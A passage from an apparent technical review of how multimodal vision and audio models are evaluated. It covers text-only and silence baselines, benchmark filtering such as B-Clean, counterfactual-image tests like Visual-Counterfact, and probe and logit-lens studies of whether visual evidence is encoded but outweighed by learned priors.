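Other researchers have found that models can answer many questions from the text alone. *MMGist* (2026) reports text-only accuracies of 66.7% on AI2D, a benchmark about diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU, the predecessor of MMMU-Pro. In *Polish Medical Visual Question Answering* (2026), models generally did better on exam questions without the image than without the question text, and they beat random guessing even with only the answer options.

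But a benchmark can avoid much of this. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) introduces one on which six open models scored 34 to 61 points lower without the images. A mirage score therefore depends on how the questions were written as well as on the model, so two models' scores are comparable only if they come from the same benchmark.

### A text-only model that outscored radiologists

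Asadi and colleagues tested how well a model could answer questions about chest X-rays from the text alone. They took Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a language model with 3 billion parameters that cannot take images, and trained it on 100,000 public questions and answers from ReXVQA, a benchmark with about 696,000 multiple-choice questions. They then tested it on questions the benchmark's makers had kept private. It outscored every frontier multimodal model in the comparison and beat the radiologists by more than 10% on average.

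Prior exposure to the test probably doesn't explain the result, because the base model was released about nine months before ReXVQA. Asadi and colleagues attribute the result to cues in the wording and to patterns across the benchmark. A model that has studied 100,000 questions from one source can learn which findings tend to be correct answers and how correct options differ in style from wrong ones. The radiologists had no such practice. The result is more about the benchmark than about perception, because it shows that a high score on ReXVQA does not require an X-ray.

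Lotfinia and colleagues tested two radiologists and a group of AI systems on a balanced set of 200 cases whose wording gave no clue to the answer. The radiologists scored 86.0% and 82.0%, while the AI systems scored between 50.0% and 73.0%.

The ReXVQA experiment also suggests that multimodal models trained on a benchmark's public questions can learn the same patterns in the text, which would raise their scores even if they became no better at reading images.

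### Telling the model to guess

Benchmark designers often look for questions that need no image by telling a model that the image is missing and asking it to guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this guess mode with what they call mirage mode, where they sent the usual prompt without the image and didn't mention that it was missing. For guess mode, they also told the model that the image had been removed, instructed it to "Take your best guess based on your knowledge", and asked for a reason.

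GPT-5.1's accuracy fell on all three benchmarks tested. Of the 30 subjects in MMMU-Pro, it did better in mirage mode on 23, better in guess mode on five, and equally well on two. If the modes were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in a thousand.

Asadi and colleagues infer that the model has two modes. They suggest that in guess mode it reasons cautiously from the question's text, and that in mirage mode it proceeds as if it had an image, which lets it use hidden patterns that cautious reasoning misses. They acknowledge that they inferred this mechanism from the model's answers and that it needs testing inside the model.

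There are simpler explanations, because the added text changed several things at once. It stated that the image was missing, invited the model to guess and required a reason. It also contradicted the rest of the prompt, which still told the model to answer from an image. Any of these changes could lower accuracy even if the model has no separate way of working. For example, a model asked for a reason may choose an option it can justify over one that merely seems familiar.

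Accuracy may also drop because the model stops giving valid answers. In *Beyond Correct Answers* (2026), GPT-4o had to answer A or B, but without an image almost none of its replies used that format. Its accuracy was 65.6 points higher with the real image than with no image, but only 15.6 points higher than with a plain grey one. Most of the larger gap therefore came from invalid replies rather than from the evidence in the image. GPT-5.1's accuracy would fall in the same way if it refused or hedged more often when its input indicated that the image was missing.

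Changing one thing at a time would help decide between these explanations. A tester could state that the image is missing without inviting a guess, invite a guess without mentioning the image, or add an irrelevant sentence of the same length. In each case, the tester would count invalid replies separately. If only the statement about the missing image lowered the accuracy of valid replies, the case for two ways of working would look much stronger.

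Whatever the cause, the result matters to benchmark designers because models normally receive questions with the standard prompt, and testing in guess mode finds fewer of the questions that they can answer with that prompt but no image.

### Removing questions that models answer without images

Researchers have been trying to fix the questions since early work on visual question answering. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* recounts that Goyal and colleagues (2017) rebalanced a dataset in which many questions had predictable answers, and that Agrawal and colleagues (2018) built test sets whose common answers differed from those in training. MMMU-Pro's designers later filtered out questions that text-only models could solve, but GPT-5.1 still scored 47.9% on the benchmark without images.

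Asadi and colleagues propose a method called B-Clean, which filters an existing benchmark for a particular group of models:

1. Run every model on the full benchmark without images and record which questions each one gets right.
2. Remove every question that at least one model got right.
3. Optionally, train a text-only model on the benchmark's training questions and the removed questions, then remove whatever it gets right as well.
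4. Run all the models with images on the questions that remain.

They applied it to GPT-5.1, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Gemini-3-Pro without the optional step. About three-quarters of the questions disappeared from each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Questions kept | GPT-5.1 | Gemini-2.5-Pro | Gemini-3-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | 240 of 1,042 | 61.5% → 15.4% | 63.5% → 22.1% | 68.8% → 23.2% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 514 of 2,000 | 65.5% → 41.1% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 77.8% → 52.3% |
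| MMMU-Pro | 428 of 1,730 | 76.0% → 67.1% | 68.0% → 68.2% | 81.0% → 72.8% |

Much of this removal could be luck. A model guessing among five options is wrong 80% of the time, so three models guessing independently are all wrong on 0.8³, or 51%, of the questions. B-Clean would remove the other 49%, even if every question required its image. With four options, as in MMMU-Pro, it would remove 58%. Each additional model would increase the share removed, and five models guessing would remove 67% of a five-option benchmark.

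The real models did better than guessing. On MicroVQA, the questions they got right without images overlapped only slightly more than coincidence would predict. If each model's successes were unrelated to the others', the three models' accuracies imply that about 219 questions would remain, and 240 did. Text that gave answers away to every model would have produced much more overlap. The models may have used different cues, but lucky guesses would produce the same pattern. The other benchmarks showed clearer signs of shared cues. On MedXpertQA-MM, 514 questions remained, compared with about 354 if successes were unrelated, and on MMMU-Pro, 428 remained, compared with about 251.

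A stricter rule for removing questions reduces the effect of lucky guesses. *Measuring Audio's Impact on Correctness* (He, Du and colleagues, 2025) labels an audio question as answerable from text only if at least two of three models get it right with silence in place of the recording. With five options, pure guessing would meet that standard for about 10% of questions, compared with 49% if one correct model were enough. Repeating the runs without images would also help, because a sampled guess that is right once is often wrong the next time. Repetition can't expose a lucky guess if the model always picks the same option.

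B-Clean also distorts the scores on the questions it keeps. GPT-5.1's 15.4% on the cleaned MicroVQA corresponds to 37 correct answers out of 240, whereas random guessing would average 48. A random guesser would do that badly about one time in 20, so luck may be part of the explanation. But the filter also pushes scores below chance. It keeps only questions that GPT-5.1 got wrong without the image, so whenever the image fails to change the model's answer, the answer is wrong again. A model that ignored images and never varied its answers would score 0% on the cleaned set, so the usual 20% baseline doesn't apply.

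The same selection makes comparisons with other models unfair. A model that wasn't used in the cleaning keeps its own lucky answers, so it would tend to score higher than an equally capable model that was used. Asadi and colleagues accept that the cleaned scores are valid only for comparing the models used in the cleaning. They also concede that some questions answerable without images may remain, and that a high removal rate doesn't necessarily mean a benchmark is bad.

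Even the comparison between those models is less precise after cleaning. Asadi and colleagues point out that the rankings changed on two benchmarks. Neither new ranking is secure. On MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 went from 8 points ahead of Gemini-2.5-Pro to 1.1 points behind, a gap of only about five of the 428 remaining questions. On MedXpertQA-MM, the same two models were within half a point of each other before cleaning and 2 points apart afterward.

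The cleaned results add to the paired comparison by showing that GPT-5.1 got 203 of the 240 remaining MicroVQA questions wrong both with and without the image. If the published scores all come from the same runs, its totals imply that at least 258 of the 641 questions it answered correctly with images were also answered correctly without them. Publishing the result for every question would have given the exact number without the need to remove any questions.

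### Audio benchmarks without the audio

Audio-language models, which take recordings and text, can also do well on benchmarks without the recordings. In MMAU-test-mini, a set of 1,000 questions about sounds, music and speech, He and colleagues replaced each recording with 30 seconds of silence. Five models averaged 49.8%, against 25.5% for random guessing. They did best on questions about general sounds (54.8%) and worst on speech (42.7%), perhaps because questions about speech can often be answered only from the speaker's words or voice.

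A question's wording can let a model answer it without the audio. For example, *All That Glitters Is Not Audio* (Foo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites an MMAU question that asks for the source of "the moo sound".

Foo and colleagues tested eight models on questions with the full audio and with no audio. They also gave the questions to each model's text backbone, the language model its developers started from before adding audio. The table gives the average accuracies, and the last column is corrected for guessing in the same way as before.

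| Benchmark | Random guessing | Text backbone | No audio | Full audio | No audio ÷ full audio | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMAU | 25.0% | 37.4% | 44.6% | 68.6% | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| MMAR | 25.0% | 30.4% | 34.2% | 56.5% | 0.61 | 0.29 |
| MMAU-Pro | 25.9% | 29.5% | 36.0% | 50.0% | 0.72 | 0.42 |

The correction changes which benchmark looks most answerable from text, and it can also reverse the conclusion about a single model. Without audio, DeSTA-2.5 kept 43% of its accuracy on MMAU, but it scored only 28.1%, barely above chance, and its corrected score is 0.08. Audio-Flamingo-3 kept 81%, and its corrected score is still 0.72. However, the correction is only as accurate as the chance level it uses. He et al. put random guessing on MMAR at 29.3% instead of 25%, which would lower the corrected score there from 0.29 to 0.18.

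Most models scored higher without audio than their text backbones. Foo and colleagues suggest that training on audio strengthened the models' reliance on text. The training may also have taught them to choose one of the listed options. On MMAU-Pro, two of the backbones scored about 20%, below the 25.9% expected from guessing, which suggests that many of their replies didn't name a valid option.

Foo and colleagues left out the recording instead of replacing it with silence because earlier work had found that silence can disturb a model's answers. The choice seems to have made little difference here. Qwen2-Audio scored 38.8% on MMAU with silence in He and colleagues' test and 38.3% with no audio in Foo and colleagues'. Qwen2.5-Omni scored 48.5% with silence and 48.7% with no audio.

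The results for individual questions show more clearly what the audio contributed. Depending on the benchmark, the models got an average of 26 to 40% of the questions right both with and without audio, and 22 to 30% right only with it. Foo and colleagues also cut the recordings into two to five equal parts and found that, for nearly 96% of the questions the models had got right only with audio, at least one part was enough for a correct answer. A correct answer from any part counted, so some of these questions probably passed because the model had several chances to guess.

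Replacing a recording with silence can also show whether a model's answers come from text supplied with it. In *Listen, Do Not Copy*, Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026) gave three models a written transcript along with a recording, and their average accuracy rose from about 53% to 94%. When the researchers replaced the recording with silence on the main transcription task, all three models scored 100%. They had copied the transcript, so their higher scores were not evidence of better listening.

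### Training gains that persist in silence

Developers often train an audio model further and present its higher benchmark score as evidence that it listens better. In *What Does LALM Post-training Learn?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this by measuring the improvement with real recordings and again with silence of the same length. They trained Qwen2-Audio-7B-Instruct using GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, with rewards for correct final answers. Its accuracy on MMAU rose by 14.8 points with the recordings and by 11.2 points with silence.

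They then repeated the extra training with silence in place of every recording. The resulting model still gained 7.6 points when tested on real audio, about half the original improvement.

Part of the gain came from the model following the answer format more often. Before training, 17.2% of its answers on MMAU matched none of the options, and afterwards 7.6% did. That fall of 9.6 points accounts for most of the gain, while wrong choices among the listed options fell by 5.2 points. When Chen and colleagues removed the options and asked for free answers, the gain with real audio shrank from 14.8 points to 2.3. Training the model on free answers from the start didn't restore the larger gain.

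Selecting questions that seem to need audio didn't solve the problem either. When He and colleagues used their filter to pick such questions for the final stage of training, their model gained 5.0 points on MMAU with the recordings and 6.4 with silence instead.

Chen and colleagues conclude that GRPO training did little to improve Qwen2-Audio's listening, but their results for individual questions are less one-sided than the totals. They examined MMAU questions that the model got wrong before training and right afterwards, excluding those that the untrained model got right under a control condition. Of the remaining 122, the trained model got 53 right and 69 wrong without sound. More than half of the corrections therefore depended on the recording, even though the gain in score without sound was about three-quarters of the total gain. For 62 of the 69, the model also needed the list of options.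 The training apparently helped it use sound to choose between written answers, but seldom to name the answer without them.

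## Changing the scene so that sight and expectation disagree

Leaving out the image shows which questions a system can answer without it, but not how the system answers them when the image is there. If it says "yellow" about a photograph of an ordinary banana, it may have read the colour from the photograph or recalled that bananas are yellow. Testing it on more photographs of yellow bananas wouldn't show which it did.

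When asked the colour of a blue banana in a picture, a system that reads the colour answers "blue", while one that relies on the prior answers "yellow". A picture like this, in which the correct answer contradicts the prior, is called a counterfactual image.

### Running the test

1. Ask the question without an image in a general form, such as "What colour is a banana?", and repeat it several times. Keep only the objects for which the system nearly always gives the same answer, because without a firm expectation there is nothing for the image to contradict.
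2. Make two images of each object, one in its usual colour and one in another colour, and change nothing else. Put both through the same editing software, so that traces of editing don't distinguish them.
3. Ask the same neutral question about each image in a new conversation. "What colour is this banana?" is neutral, but "Is this yellow banana ripe?" supplies the expected answer.
4. Sort the answers about the counterfactual images into those that follow the image, those that follow the prior and those that do neither.

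Several people should also look at the altered pictures. If they can't agree that the banana is blue, a system's failure to say so means little.

The numbers below are illustrative. They show how three systems might do on 100 objects.

| System (illustrative) | Standard images: correct | Counterfactual: follows image | Counterfactual: follows prior | Counterfactual: neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
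| A | 96 | 90 | 4 | 6 |
| B | 97 | 22 | 70 | 8 |
| C | 60 | 55 | 5 | 40 |

On ordinary photographs, B looks slightly better than A. On the altered ones, B names the usual colour 70 times, so much of its success with ordinary photographs probably came from its prior expectations. C makes many mistakes on the altered photographs, but it makes nearly as many on the ordinary ones and rarely names the usual colour, so its problem is that it reads colours badly.

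The image must still have influenced most of B's 22 image-following answers, since a system that ignored the pictures would almost never name the altered colour. This reasoning fails if the question offers a choice between blue and yellow, because random guesses would then match the image half the time.

A system that follows the prior can still use part of the picture. Suppose a system answers "four" when asked how many legs "this animal" has, and the picture shows a puma with five. It had to use the picture to recognise the puma, but it took the number of legs from memory. If the tester swapped in a picture of a chicken, the answer would change to "two", and the system would seem to be counting. The tester can expose the problem only with a picture that keeps the puma and changes the number of legs.

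### The Visual-Counterfact dataset

Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025), in *Pixels Versus Priors*, built a dataset of matched pairs called Visual-Counterfact. For the colour pairs, they found photographs of objects with a well-known colour on white backgrounds and shifted the hue while keeping texture and shading. For the size pairs, they placed two objects side by side on a line and reversed which one was larger, so that a cherry, for example, appears about three times as wide as a squirrel. They count 575 colour pairs and 877 size pairs. Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, report 493 colour examples and 727 size examples for the same dataset.

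Golovanevsky and colleagues asked three models about the object in the picture ("What color is this strawberry?") and about the object in general ("What color are most strawberries?"). The table gives their accuracy on the colour pairs.

| Model | "This", standard image | "This", counterfactual | "Most", standard image | "Most", counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Next | 82.1% | 81.7% | 84.2% | 37.9% |
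| Qwen2-VL | 85.2% | 83.7% | 87.1% | 47.5% |
| Janus-Pro | 86.8% | 82.6% | 84.5% | 43.3% |

When the question was about "this" object, recolouring it lowered the models' accuracy by less than five points. Most of the remaining errors were disagreements over similar shades, such as gold and orange. The models got 16 to 18% of answers wrong on the counterfactual images, and without the standard images for comparison, a reader might have blamed the prior for all of these errors.

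The models also followed the image when they should have used general knowledge. Most strawberries are red even if the one in the picture is blue, yet the models answered these "most" questions correctly less than half the time. A high image-following rate therefore doesn't show that a system uses the image only when it should.

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues tested ten models on the colour examples by comparing each model's final scores for the answer shown in the image and the answer expected from prior knowledge. The image's answer scored higher in 58% of examples for InternVL2-8B and in 96% for LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2-VL-72B. They tested a larger version in three model families. The larger version favoured the image's answer more often in two of them, and the rate stayed at 91% in the third. But this measure can differ greatly from accuracy. They also report that InternVL2-8B was 83.6%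 accurate on a random 293 of the 493 examples, and the choice of examples can't explain a gap that large.

The dataset has three weaknesses. On a white background, the object is the only coloured thing in the picture, so a system could answer correctly by naming the strongest colour without connecting it to the object. The expected colours come from people and GPT-4o, and may not all be the ones a tested model would predict. The altered colours came from those LLaVA-Next ranked least likely, so the conflict may be sharper for LLaVA-Next than for other models.

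The size questions are even less reliable. A large picture of a cherry beside a small picture of a squirrel doesn't show that the real cherry is bigger, so a system that answers "squirrel" may have taken the question to be about real size. The wording also matters. When Nooralahzadeh and colleagues replaced "bigger" with "smaller", agreement between the results fell to 48–54%, whereas the winning answer agreed 93.9% of the time across eight ordinary rewordings of the test questions.

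They suspect that the models partly match keywords. A model may also just name the most prominent object. It would then answer "cherry" to both questions, which counts as following the image for "bigger" and following the prior for "smaller". A tester can guard against this by asking both questions and counting an example as image-following only if both answers fit the picture.

### Altered logos and animals

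Counting tests give very different results from colour tests. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, made small changes to familiar things, such as a fourth stripe on an Adidas logo, a third leg on a bird or an extra row on a chessboard. They asked five models neutral questions such as "How many legs does this animal have?". Some earlier benchmarks put a false statement in the question, which made it hard to tell whether the image or the wording caused an error.

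Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini all answered every question about the unaltered images correctly. On the altered images, their average accuracy was 17.05%, and 75.70% of their answers matched the familiar number or fact. Accuracy was 2.12% for animals with an extra leg, 0.44% for altered car logos and 17.57% for altered shoe logos, which take up more of the picture.

The perfect score on unaltered images shows that the models recognise a puma and know how many legs pumas have, but they could have answered from memory without counting. An invented creature with five legs would test counting better, because no model would have an expectation about it. Still, poor counting alone should produce a spread of wrong numbers, and most of the wrong answers here were the expected number. The models also did badly when they only had to answer yes or no. On questions like "Is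 this an animal with 4 legs?", they were right about altered images 25.11% of the time, about half the rate of random guessing.

For one task that needed no knowledge of the world, Vo and colleagues drew grids in which the number of circles or tally marks followed a regular pattern in every cell but one. They then asked the models about that cell. The models answered correctly 22% of the time, gave the number that fit the pattern 43%, and gave some other number 34%. The expected number came from the rest of the picture, so even a perfect record of what a model learned in training would not have shown what it was.

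Vo and colleagues report similar behaviour from GPT-5 and Grok-4. *Seeing or Knowing?* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that three small open models, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, Qwen3.5-4B and Gemma-4-E2B, scored close to zero on the altered animals. Neither result shows how the largest current models would perform. A test of those models should use new pictures, because developers may have trained on the published ones.

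Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Words Speak Louder than Images*, observe that studies of language bias in these models often conflict, and attribute this to the difficulty of tracing the bias through a model whose workings are hidden. The gap between over 80% on recoloured objects and 17% on altered counts also has simpler explanations. Colour covers the whole object, while an extra leg is one small part that the model must find and tell apart from the others. The two studies also tested different models. An image-following rate therefore applies only to the kind of feature tested, and a system that correctly reports blue bananas may still miscount the stripes on a shoe.

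### The same fact in a sentence and in a picture

A system might follow its prior because it can't read the picture or because it gives too little weight to anything that contradicts what it learned. Researchers can compare these explanations by stating the surprising fact in words. Li and colleagues did this with WhatIfVis, a benchmark of 3,049 examples about colour, count, size, weight and surroundings. Each example pairs a counterfactual image, such as the Eiffel Tower in a desert, with a sentence stating the same thing.

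They told six open models either to use only the evidence or to ignore it, then checked whether each model gave a higher probability to the answer that matched the evidence or the one that matched the prior. When told to use the evidence, the models gave its answer the higher probability 73.9% of the time if the evidence was a sentence, but only 45.7% of the time if it was an image. When told to ignore it, they gave the prior's answer the higher probability about equally often for sentences (69.5%) and images (68.9%).

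Li and colleagues also report how often a model obeyed both instructions on the same example. We can use these averages to work out what happened on the other examples.

| Preferred answer under the two instructions | Image | Sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Changed as instructed | 14.7% | 43.4% |
| The evidence's answer both times | 31.0% | 30.5% |
| The prior's answer both times | 54.2% | 26.1% |

With images, the instruction did not change the models' preferred answer in about 85% of examples. The models stuck to the evidence equally often in both forms, but they stuck to the prior twice as often when the evidence was an image.

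This gap measures more than neglect of images, because a model has to count the legs in a picture of a five-legged animal but can read the number in a sentence. Li and colleagues therefore treat the text result as an upper limit. As that difference in difficulty would suggest, the gap was wider for counting than for colour. The models obeyed both instructions on 32.8% of colour examples with images and 49.1% with sentences, while for counting the figures were 2.8% and 60.4%. Li and colleagues also required the models to answer without intermediate reasoning, which probably hurt counting more than colour.

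Even so, difficulty in reading the picture can't fully explain the results. Fine-tuning only on examples about surroundings raised the share with images from 14.7% to 52.7% on average, and it produced large gains on colour, which the training hadn't covered. The models' activations also suggest that they often retain the visual information when they answer from the prior.

### Wrong images, irrelevant edits and shuffled frames

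A counterfactual image tests one feature of a scene, while a wrong-image control tests whether the system notices that the whole picture is the wrong one for the question. The tester supplies a real image of the right kind, such as another patient's chest X-ray, and asks about something that only the original shows. The system should say that the picture doesn't show it. A system can't pass just by detecting that there is a file or that it contains an X-ray, because both are also true of the wrong image.

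Ahmed and colleagues used this control to compare ways of training Qwen2.5-VL-7B to decline. The table shows the share of replies that an AI judge classed as mirages and the share of valid images on which the model wrongly declined.

| Images in the extra training | Blank image | Wrong image, same field | Wrong image, other field | Declined a valid image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 72.4% | 37.2% | 24.6% | 1.6% |
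| Valid and blank | 0.0% | 91.6% | 91.6% | 0.0% |
| Valid, blank and both kinds of wrong image | 0.0% | 17.0% | 1.4% | 22.2% |

The model trained on valid and blank images passed every blank-image trial but treated almost any other image as if it supported the question. A test that used only blank images would have missed this failure. Adding wrong images to the training helped much more, but wrong images from the same field remained the hardest, and the model now declined to answer for more than a fifth of valid images.

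These are probably overestimates, because the judge classed more replies as mirages than people did. Two human annotators also disagreed more often on the same-field cases (46 of 140) than on the blank-image cases (13 of 140).

The tester can edit irrelevant features to check that the answer is not just a reaction to any change in the picture. The answer should still be "blue" after the blue banana is moved, the tablecloth is changed or the file is saved at a different compression level. A yellow banana on a blue cloth is especially useful, because a system that reports the strongest colour in the picture will call the banana blue.

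Vo and colleagues removed the backgrounds from their altered images. The scenery behind a puma doesn't affect how many legs it has, yet average accuracy across all the tasks rose from 17.05% to 38.14%, and the share of answers that followed the prior fell from 75.70% to 35.12%. They conclude that the background encourages the models to give the familiar answer. But the share of prior-following answers fell almost twice as much as accuracy rose, so other mistakes replaced many of those answers. Removing the background also made some tasks simpler. In the grids, for example, the other cells were the background, so removing them also removed the pattern that could mislead the model.

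Shuffling a video's frames changes their order but leaves each frame intact. If a system answers questions such as "Did she open the door before picking up the bag?" equally well after shuffling, it didn't need the order and may have relied on single frames or on what people usually do. A drop in accuracy is harder to interpret, because shuffled video is unusual and may confuse the system for other reasons.

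Playing the clip backwards is a better counterfactual when the action is reversible. A door that opened now closes, so there is a definite new answer, and the motion remains smooth. The tester should also find out which frames reach the model, because many products sample only a few per clip. If the model receives just one frame, neither test can show whether it uses the order of frames.

### When relying on the prior is reasonable

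Someone might object that a system which answers "yellow" about a blue banana is reasoning well. Yellow bananas are common and blue ones are not, and cameras produce false colours in bad light. Bayes' rule describes how a system should combine its expectation with the image:

$$\frac{P(\text{blue}\mid\text{image})}{P(\text{yellow}\mid\text{image})}=\frac{P(\text{blue})}{P(\text{yellow})}\times\frac{P(\text{image}\mid\text{blue})}{P(\text{image}\mid\text{yellow})}$$

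Suppose a system expects a thousand yellow bananas for every blue one. If a dim photograph is 20 times more likely with a blue banana than with a yellow one, yellow is still ahead by 50 to 1, so "yellow" is the better guess. If a sharp photograph in daylight is 100,000 times more likely with a blue banana, blue is ahead by 100 to 1, and "yellow" is no longer defensible.

The objection is therefore right about poor images, and a tester can find out how far it applies by blurring or darkening both images in each pair in steps and recording the image-following rate at each step. A system that weighs its evidence sensibly follows the image when it is sharp and moves towards the prior as the quality drops. If a system neglects the image, it follows the prior even when the image is sharp, and improving the quality barely changes its answers.

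An object with no usual colour helps show how much information is left in a blurred picture. Suppose that, at some level of blur, a system shown a blue mug gives blue 99 times the probability of yellow. If it would give the two colours equal probability without the picture, that factor of 99 comes from the picture. If the system would favour yellow by 50 to 1 for a banana without the picture, equally strong evidence that the banana is blue should leave blue ahead by about 2 to 1. A system that still answers "yellow" is giving the picture too little weight. The calculation is rough because a model's stated or computed probabilities may be inaccurate.

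The results from Vo and colleagues fit neglect better than sensible weighting, though not perfectly. They showed the models each picture at three sizes, with the longer side at 384, 768 or 1,152 pixels, and found little difference in accuracy. Telling the models to rely only on details in the image helped only slightly, so the main cause of their errors was probably not that they misunderstood what they were being asked. However, enlarging a picture adds no detail, and the models did worse on the logos on cars, which were smaller, than on those on shoes. People working under time limits scored between about 45% and 96%, so some of the pictures were hard for them too.

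A guess can also be reasonable without being based on the image. For example, a system that calls a banana in a dark photograph "yellow" may be relying only on what bananas usually look like. It would help the user more to say that the photograph is too dark to judge the color and that bananas are usually yellow. This matters most when the user is looking for an exception, as a doctor reading a scan usually is.

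Training can make that kind of reply more likely. When Ahmed and colleagues blurred valid images, the rate at which one of the models they had trained to decline did so rose from 22.2% to 74.8%. The model's replies therefore depended on image quality, but even before the blurring it declined many images it could have used.

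## Reading internal activations for signs of visual evidence

When a model labels a blue banana yellow, the colour may never have reached its language model, or it may have arrived but been outweighed by the learned expectation that bananas are yellow. Fixing the first problem requires a better vision encoder, while fixing the second requires a language model that makes better use of what it receives. To tell which occurred, researchers examine the model's activations, the vectors it computes between input and answer. Outsiders can do this only with open models, so we can learn little about the leading commercial systems from the published results.

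### Linear probes

A linear probe is a small classifier that reads one property from a model's activations. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) traces the method to Alain and Bengio, who used it in 2016 to study image classifiers. To build a probe for "blue", a researcher runs the model on many pictures of known colour and records the vector *h* at one layer. The researcher then fits weights *w* and a constant *b* so that

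$$p(\text{blue}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

is high for blue objects and low for others. The model itself stays unchanged. Testing the probe on new pictures, and repeating the process at every layer, shows where the colour can be read.

Researchers often report results as an AUC, the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen blue object above a randomly chosen object of another colour. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. They keep the probe simple because a powerful classifier could compute the property itself, as it could from the raw pixels.

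Yu and Lee (2025), in *How Multimodal LLMs Solve Image Tasks*, trained a probe at each of the 32 layers of LLaVA-1.5 to predict a dog's breed from the vector at the last position of the prompt. They showed the model photographs of dogs, asked whether each image showed an animal, and kept only the photographs for which the model answered "yes". The question and answer were always the same, so information about the breed could come only from the picture.

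Changing "show" to "feature" in the question lowered the probe's accuracy at layer 13 by about 40%, and it recovered in later layers. The information about the breed was still present, but the new wording had changed the vectors so that the probe no longer fitted them. A probe's failure is therefore weak evidence that the information is missing.

A successful probe needs controls too. In *A failure of Imagination* (2026), probes that counted shapes did better than chance on the language models inside two VLMs, but about equally well on similar models trained only on text, so the above-chance scores didn't show that training on images had added anything. The paper also retrained its probes on a model with random weights to see how much a probe can achieve when the model has learned nothing.

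How pictures are split between training and test sets also matters. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) trained probes to tell altered images from originals and kept both versions of each picture in the same set. Otherwise, a probe might do well on a test picture because it had been trained on a nearly identical one.

### The logit lens

A model normally converts only its last layer's vector into logits. The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the same conversion to the vector at an earlier layer. Unlike a probe, it needs no training. The result shows which word the model would rank highest if its computation stopped at that layer. For the blue banana, "yellow" might rank first at layer 10 and "blue" at layer 20.

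The lens's main weakness is that vectors in earlier layers may not be in the form that the output step decodes. If "blue" has a low score at layer 10, the colour may be missing or may be stored in another form. The lens is especially unreliable on image tokens. *When Language Overwrites Vision* (2026) found that the lens decoded many image patches as commas, articles and prepositions, even in late layers. Removing a component associated with text yielded words such as "bench" and "refrigerator".

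The logit lens also tends to return a likely next word instead of a description. *LatentLens* (2026) gives an example in which the logit lens returns "potato" for a patch whose closest match among text vectors is "couch".

The result can depend on which written forms of a word researchers check. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues checked up to six forms of each colour word, including capitalised forms and forms with a leading space. For the model BLIP-2, the average rank of the image's answer among all possible tokens improved from 170 with one form to 2.8 with the full set. If they had checked only one form, the colour would have seemed to have almost no influence on the output.

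### Tracking two answers through ten models

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues used both tools on the recoloured objects in Visual-Counterfact. At each layer, they compared the logit of the image's answer ("blue") with that of the prior's answer ("yellow"). They define the crossover as the first layer from which the logit of the image's answer stays higher. Each of the ten models had an average crossover on colour between 36% and 71% of the way through its layers.

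An early crossover did not guarantee that a model would favour the image's answer. Of the seven smaller models, LLaVA-OneVision favoured the image's answer most often and InternVL2-8B least often, yet they crossed over at similar depths, 60% and 66%.

The crossover doesn't show whether the image's colour was available in the examples where "yellow" won. To test this, the researchers trained linear probes and found an AUC above 0.86 as early as a tenth of the way through the layers. They report this for every model but give detailed results only for the seven smaller ones, where the AUC ranged from 0.865 for LLaVA-Next to 1.000 for InternVL2-8B. Within each of those seven models, the probe's average confidence in the image's colour differed by less than 0.03 between the examples where the image's answer won and those where the prior's did.

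These results are strong evidence against the idea that the colour was lost when the image was encoded. InternVL2-8B had a perfect probe score, yet it favoured the image's answer in the smallest share of examples. But the plain white backgrounds make the test easy, because a probe can succeed by detecting blue anywhere in the picture. The researchers say more targeted probes would be needed to separate the attribute from features correlated with it.

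They also asked which internal measurement predicts how often a model follows the image. They measured encoding strength as the distance between a model's vectors for the blue and yellow versions of an object. Across models, this distance had a rank correlation of 0.198 with how often the model followed the image. The final-layer logit gap, which is the "blue" logit minus the "yellow" logit, had a correlation of 0.847. They conclude that models fail because of how they weigh the two answers, not because of what they encode.

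These correlations can't support that conclusion. With seven models, the approximate 95% intervals are −0.65 to 0.83 for encoding strength and 0.26 to 0.98 for the logit gap. The logit gap is also almost the same as the outcome it is supposed to predict, since an example counts as following the image when "blue" has the higher final logit. Encoding strength is a distance that depends on the overall scale of a model's vectors, so DeepSeek-Janus's value being 47 times that of LLaVA-Next doesn't mean that it encoded colour 47 times as well.

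Comparisons within one model avoid the problem of scale. In each of the ten models, the average distance for examples where the answer followed the image was between 0.81 and 1.20 times the average for examples where it followed the prior. Together with the probe results, this is much better support for the claim that the colour was present but outweighed.

Greater size seems to help some models. In the InternVL2 family, the image's answer won in 58% of examples for the 8-billion-parameter version and 87% for the 26-billion-parameter version, and the crossover moved from 66% to 37% of the model's depth. But the larger model was sensitive to wording. When the question began "Can you tell me" or "Describe", its share fell to 55–57%, about the same as the smaller model's with the standard question.

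### How many errors have the evidence inside

Recoloured objects on white backgrounds are unusual, so the balance between missing and unused evidence might differ in ordinary photographs. In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) estimated this balance for questions about the colour, material and shape of objects in about 6,000 crowded scenes. They applied the logit lens to the image tokens covering an object and measured how highly the correct word ranked against the alternatives, such as "red" against ten other colours. They used a small classifier to combine the rankings from all layers and detect whether evidence for the correct answer was present. A second test used attention to check whether the model had located the object.

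By this method, the evidence was present in 84.4% of LLaVA-1.6-7B's errors and 70.0% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's. Because probes can be wrong, the researchers also calculated lower limits of 77.5% and 61.0%.

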